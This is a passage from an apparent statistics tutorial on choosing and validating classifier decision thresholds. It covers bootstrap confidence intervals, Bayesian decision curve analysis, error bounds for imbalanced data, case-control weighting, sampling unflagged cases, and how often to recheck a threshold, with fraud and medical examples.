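The bootstrap estimates sampling error from a single data set. The analyst draws cases at random from the validation data, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some cases then appear several times and others not at all. The analyst repeats this perhaps 1,000 times.

To find the error in the payoff at one threshold, the analyst keeps the threshold fixed and recalculates the payoff in every sample. The middle 95% of the results is an approximate 95% confidence interval. For Biao's test data, the interval for the cost would be roughly 710 to 1,650, around the observed 1,181.

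The analyst repeats the whole search in each sample and records the selected threshold to see how much it varies. To estimate the overstatement from the same samples, the analyst takes the selected threshold's payoff in each sample and subtracts its payoff in the original data, scaled to the same number of cases. The analyst then subtracts the average difference from the original result.

Even in large samples, the bootstrap doesn't correctly reproduce the spread of a threshold chosen by searching the data, because the same few events recur in every draw. Drawing smaller samples without replacement is safer, but the analyst then has to scale the spread down to the full sample size. The bootstrap also fails when no validation case scores above the threshold, because every resample then has a payoff of exactly zero and the interval has no width. In simulations with a weak model and about 100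 events among 10,000 cases, *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis With Bayesdca* (Cruz and Korthauer, 2024) found that bootstrap intervals at a threshold of 75% almost never contained the true net benefit.

### Should a wide interval change the decision?

Several statisticians have proposed confidence intervals and significance tests for net benefit, the measure that decision curves plot. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, argue that using these intervals and tests to make decisions does harm. They reason that somebody has to choose a policy today, and the best choice is the one with the highest expected benefit, even if its advantage is small and uncertain. They compare this to choosing between two buses to the station, one that arrives in time on 70% of days and another that does so on 67%. The traveller should take the first bus even though the difference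 is not statistically significant.

Their medical example is a model that decides which men should have a prostate biopsy, tested on 600 men, a quarter of whom have high-grade cancer. At a threshold of 10%, using the model instead of doing a biopsy on every man is equivalent to avoiding nine biopsies per 100 men without missing more cancers, but the confidence interval for the difference just includes zero. A study would need four or five times as many men to have a reasonable chance of a significant result. At a threshold of 7.5% it would need about 12,000 men, and at 5% even 250,000 would probably not be enough. Doctors who waited for a significant result would keep doing unnecessary biopsies for years.

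Vickers and colleagues would use the uncertainty to decide whether to collect more data, but Cruz and Korthauer allow that a risk-averse hospital may want stronger evidence before it replaces an established test. If the new test's advantage turns out to be luck, the hospital can't recover the money it spent on the change or undo harm to patients.

That objection is much weaker for a threshold. An operator can usually change it in a minute and change it back, so it makes sense to use the best estimate. But a threshold chosen by search has an unfair advantage on the data used to choose it, so the operator should compare it with the computed threshold on other data.

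#### Bayesian decision curves

Cruz and Korthauer replace the interval with probabilities that are easier to use and need only counts to calculate. If a classifier catches 76 events and misses 23, and every catch rate was considered equally plausible beforehand, the catch rate has a beta distribution with parameters 77 and 24. The base rate and the share of non-events not flagged have similar distributions. The software draws a value from each of the three distributions, calculates the net benefit, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of draws in which a model has the highest net benefit is the probability that it is the best choice.

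The method has been applied to ADNEX, a model for ovarian tumours, with data on 2,403 patients, 980 of whom had cancer. At a threshold of 6%, the probability that ADNEX is better than treating everyone exceeds 99.9%, even though the intervals for the two overlap. Both estimates rise and fall together with the number of cancers in the sample, so the difference between them is precise. At a threshold of 41%, the probability that ADNEX beats a hypothetical existing test is only 74%.

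The draws also give the value of perfect information about the classifier's performance, rather than about the payoffs. For ADNEX, this is at most about 0.003, or three more cases detected per 1,000 patients after allowing for false alarms. An operator can compare this with the cost of a larger study.

### What theory guarantees

Until recently, most theoretical guarantees for classifiers concerned accuracy. Singh and Khim (2021), in *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy*, cover any measure that depends only on the four outcome counts and never gets worse when the classifier corrects an error. They prove that a threshold on the true probability is optimal, although cases exactly at the threshold may have to be decided at random. They also divide a real classifier's shortfall from this optimum into the loss from errors in the estimated probabilities and the loss from choosing the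 threshold on a finite sample.

The second part has an explicit limit. With n validation cases and probability at least 1 − δ, the observed share of cases with each of the four outcomes is within

√((8/n) × ln(32(2n + 1)/δ))

of the true share, at every threshold at once. For 100,000 cases and δ = 0.05, this is 3.9 percentage points. In the running example, caught events make up only 0.38% of cases, so the guarantee would hold even if the classifier caught nothing. The formula counts cases, and a useful limit for rare events has to count events.

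*Sharp error bounds for imbalanced classification* (Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin, 2023) proves a limit on the error proportional to 1/√(nπ), where n is the number of cases and π is the base rate. Earlier limits were proportional to 1/(π√n), so the new one is about 14 times tighter in the running example. Since nπ is the expected number of events, 100,000 cases with 500 events give roughly the same guarantee as a balanced problem with a sample of about 500. Under further conditions the error falls faster, in proportion to 1/(nπ), and the paper's simulations with logistic regression matched that rate. These results weight the two error *rates* equally, which implies the same payoffs as Youden's index. They also contain unspecified constants, so they show how precision grows with the number of events but not how many events an operator needs.

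The kind of rarity matters too. Singh and Khim distinguish problems in which even the most suspicious cases are rarely events from problems in which some cases are almost certainly events. They study a method that estimates a case's probability of being an event from the outcomes of its k most similar past cases. In the first kind of problem, k should be much larger than usual, because a small group contains too few events. In the second kind, such a large k hides the few obvious events among ordinary cases. In an experiment where both kinds had the same base rate and used the same large k, the largest error shrank with more data only in the first kind.

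*Balancing the Scales* (2025) derives limits on error with a separate term for each class. Each term depends on the class's count and on how far its cases should lie from the decision boundary. A developer can therefore require more distance for events than for non-events. This helps with training a classifier, but the developer must still choose a threshold afterwards.

### Samples with too many events

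When outcomes or measurements are expensive to collect, researchers often use a case-control sample, which includes all the events but only some of the non-events. This is efficient because non-events add so little information, but it makes every count of non-events too low. Weighting each observation by the inverse of its probability of being sampled corrects the counts.

Suppose the operator in the running example keeps all 500 events and a random 5,000 of the 99,500 non-events. Each sampled non-event then gets a weight of 19.9. At the 2% threshold, the sample contains about 175 false alarms, or 3,490 when weighted. The typical chance error in the monthly payoff rises only from about 9,500 to 9,900, although the sample is a twentieth of the size.

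Omitting the weights would make false alarms seem 19.9 times rarer than they are. The search would then settle near a threshold of 0.1%, which loses about 30,000 a month compared with never flagging.

Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024) tested the weights on a breast-cancer model in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*. Their full data covered 4,377 Dutch women, 163 of whom developed cancer within ten years. They drew samples containing all 163 of these women and 163 others. The full data had 1.69 times as many cancers as the model predicted. The samples gave a ratio of 18.38 without weights and 1.68 with them. The unweighted decision curve also suggested that the model was no better than screening everyone, but in the full data it was better at thresholds from 3% to 7.5%.

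If the researchers matched each event to a similar non-event, for example by age or length of follow-up, the non-events had different chances of being selected and need different weights. For the bootstrap, Rentroia-Pacheco and colleagues recommend drawing matched pairs instead of individuals.

### When only flagged cases have known outcomes

If a bank investigates only flagged payments and records all the others as honest, lowering the threshold appears to add false alarms and no catches. A search on such data can therefore raise the threshold but never lower it. If chance raises the threshold one month, the bank stops recording the events that score below it, and later searches can't correct the mistake.

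The operator can correct the data by investigating a random sample of unflagged cases and weighting them as in a case-control sample. Depression researchers do this when they interview everyone with a high questionnaire score but only some of the others. Levis and colleagues mention such weights when they describe their earlier analysis of the same data.

It is better to sample cases that score just below break-even than to sample at random from all the cases below it. In the running example, about 96,100 cases a month score below 2%, and 123 of them are events. A random 1,000 of these cases would contain about one event, and reviewing them would cost 9,400 more than it gained. A sample of 500 from the 2,830 cases that score between 1% and 2% would contain about seven events. Reviewing it would cost only about 1,500 more than it gained, because cases just below break-even are nearly worth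 reviewing.

Seven events are too few to judge by, but after three months there should be about 21 if the scores are accurate. If the true odds are twice what the scores imply, there will be about 42, far more than chance would plausibly explain. A smaller sample of low-scoring cases is still needed to detect frauds that look completely ordinary, and finding enough of these frauds to be informative may take a year.

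Scikit-learn recommends confirming an estimated payoff with a live experiment that randomly assigns cases to two policies. To compare two thresholds on one score, the operator can usually just use the lower threshold for a while and record the outcomes of the cases that score between the two, without random assignment. Using 1% instead of 2% for a month would cost about 8,000.

### How often to review the threshold

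The right interval between checks depends on how quickly events accumulate. Of every 50 events in the running example, about nine have scores between 1% and 4%. If the true odds double, there will be about 18, a difference of three times the usual chance variation. Fifty events are therefore roughly enough to detect an error that would reduce the payoff by 5%, provided the operator also samples cases below the threshold. At 500 events a month, a monthly check is more than sufficient. At ten a month, the data can support a check only about every five or six months.

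An operator who repeats the search after every 50 events, instead of only running the check, will move the threshold by a factor of about 1.6 in the odds by chance alone and lose about 2% of the payoff. It is better to keep the threshold until the check shows a clear discrepancy, then recalibrate on all the outcomes that are still relevant. A new search makes sense after several hundred events.

When the cost of a review or the estimate of the harm changes, the operator can recompute t\* the same day and shouldn't wait for more outcomes. A new version of the model needs a calibration check before the operator uses the old threshold with it. Old outcomes also become less useful when the events themselves change, which is a particular problem with fraud. Biao's data cover only two days of payments, so resampling them can't show how that threshold would have performed a year later.
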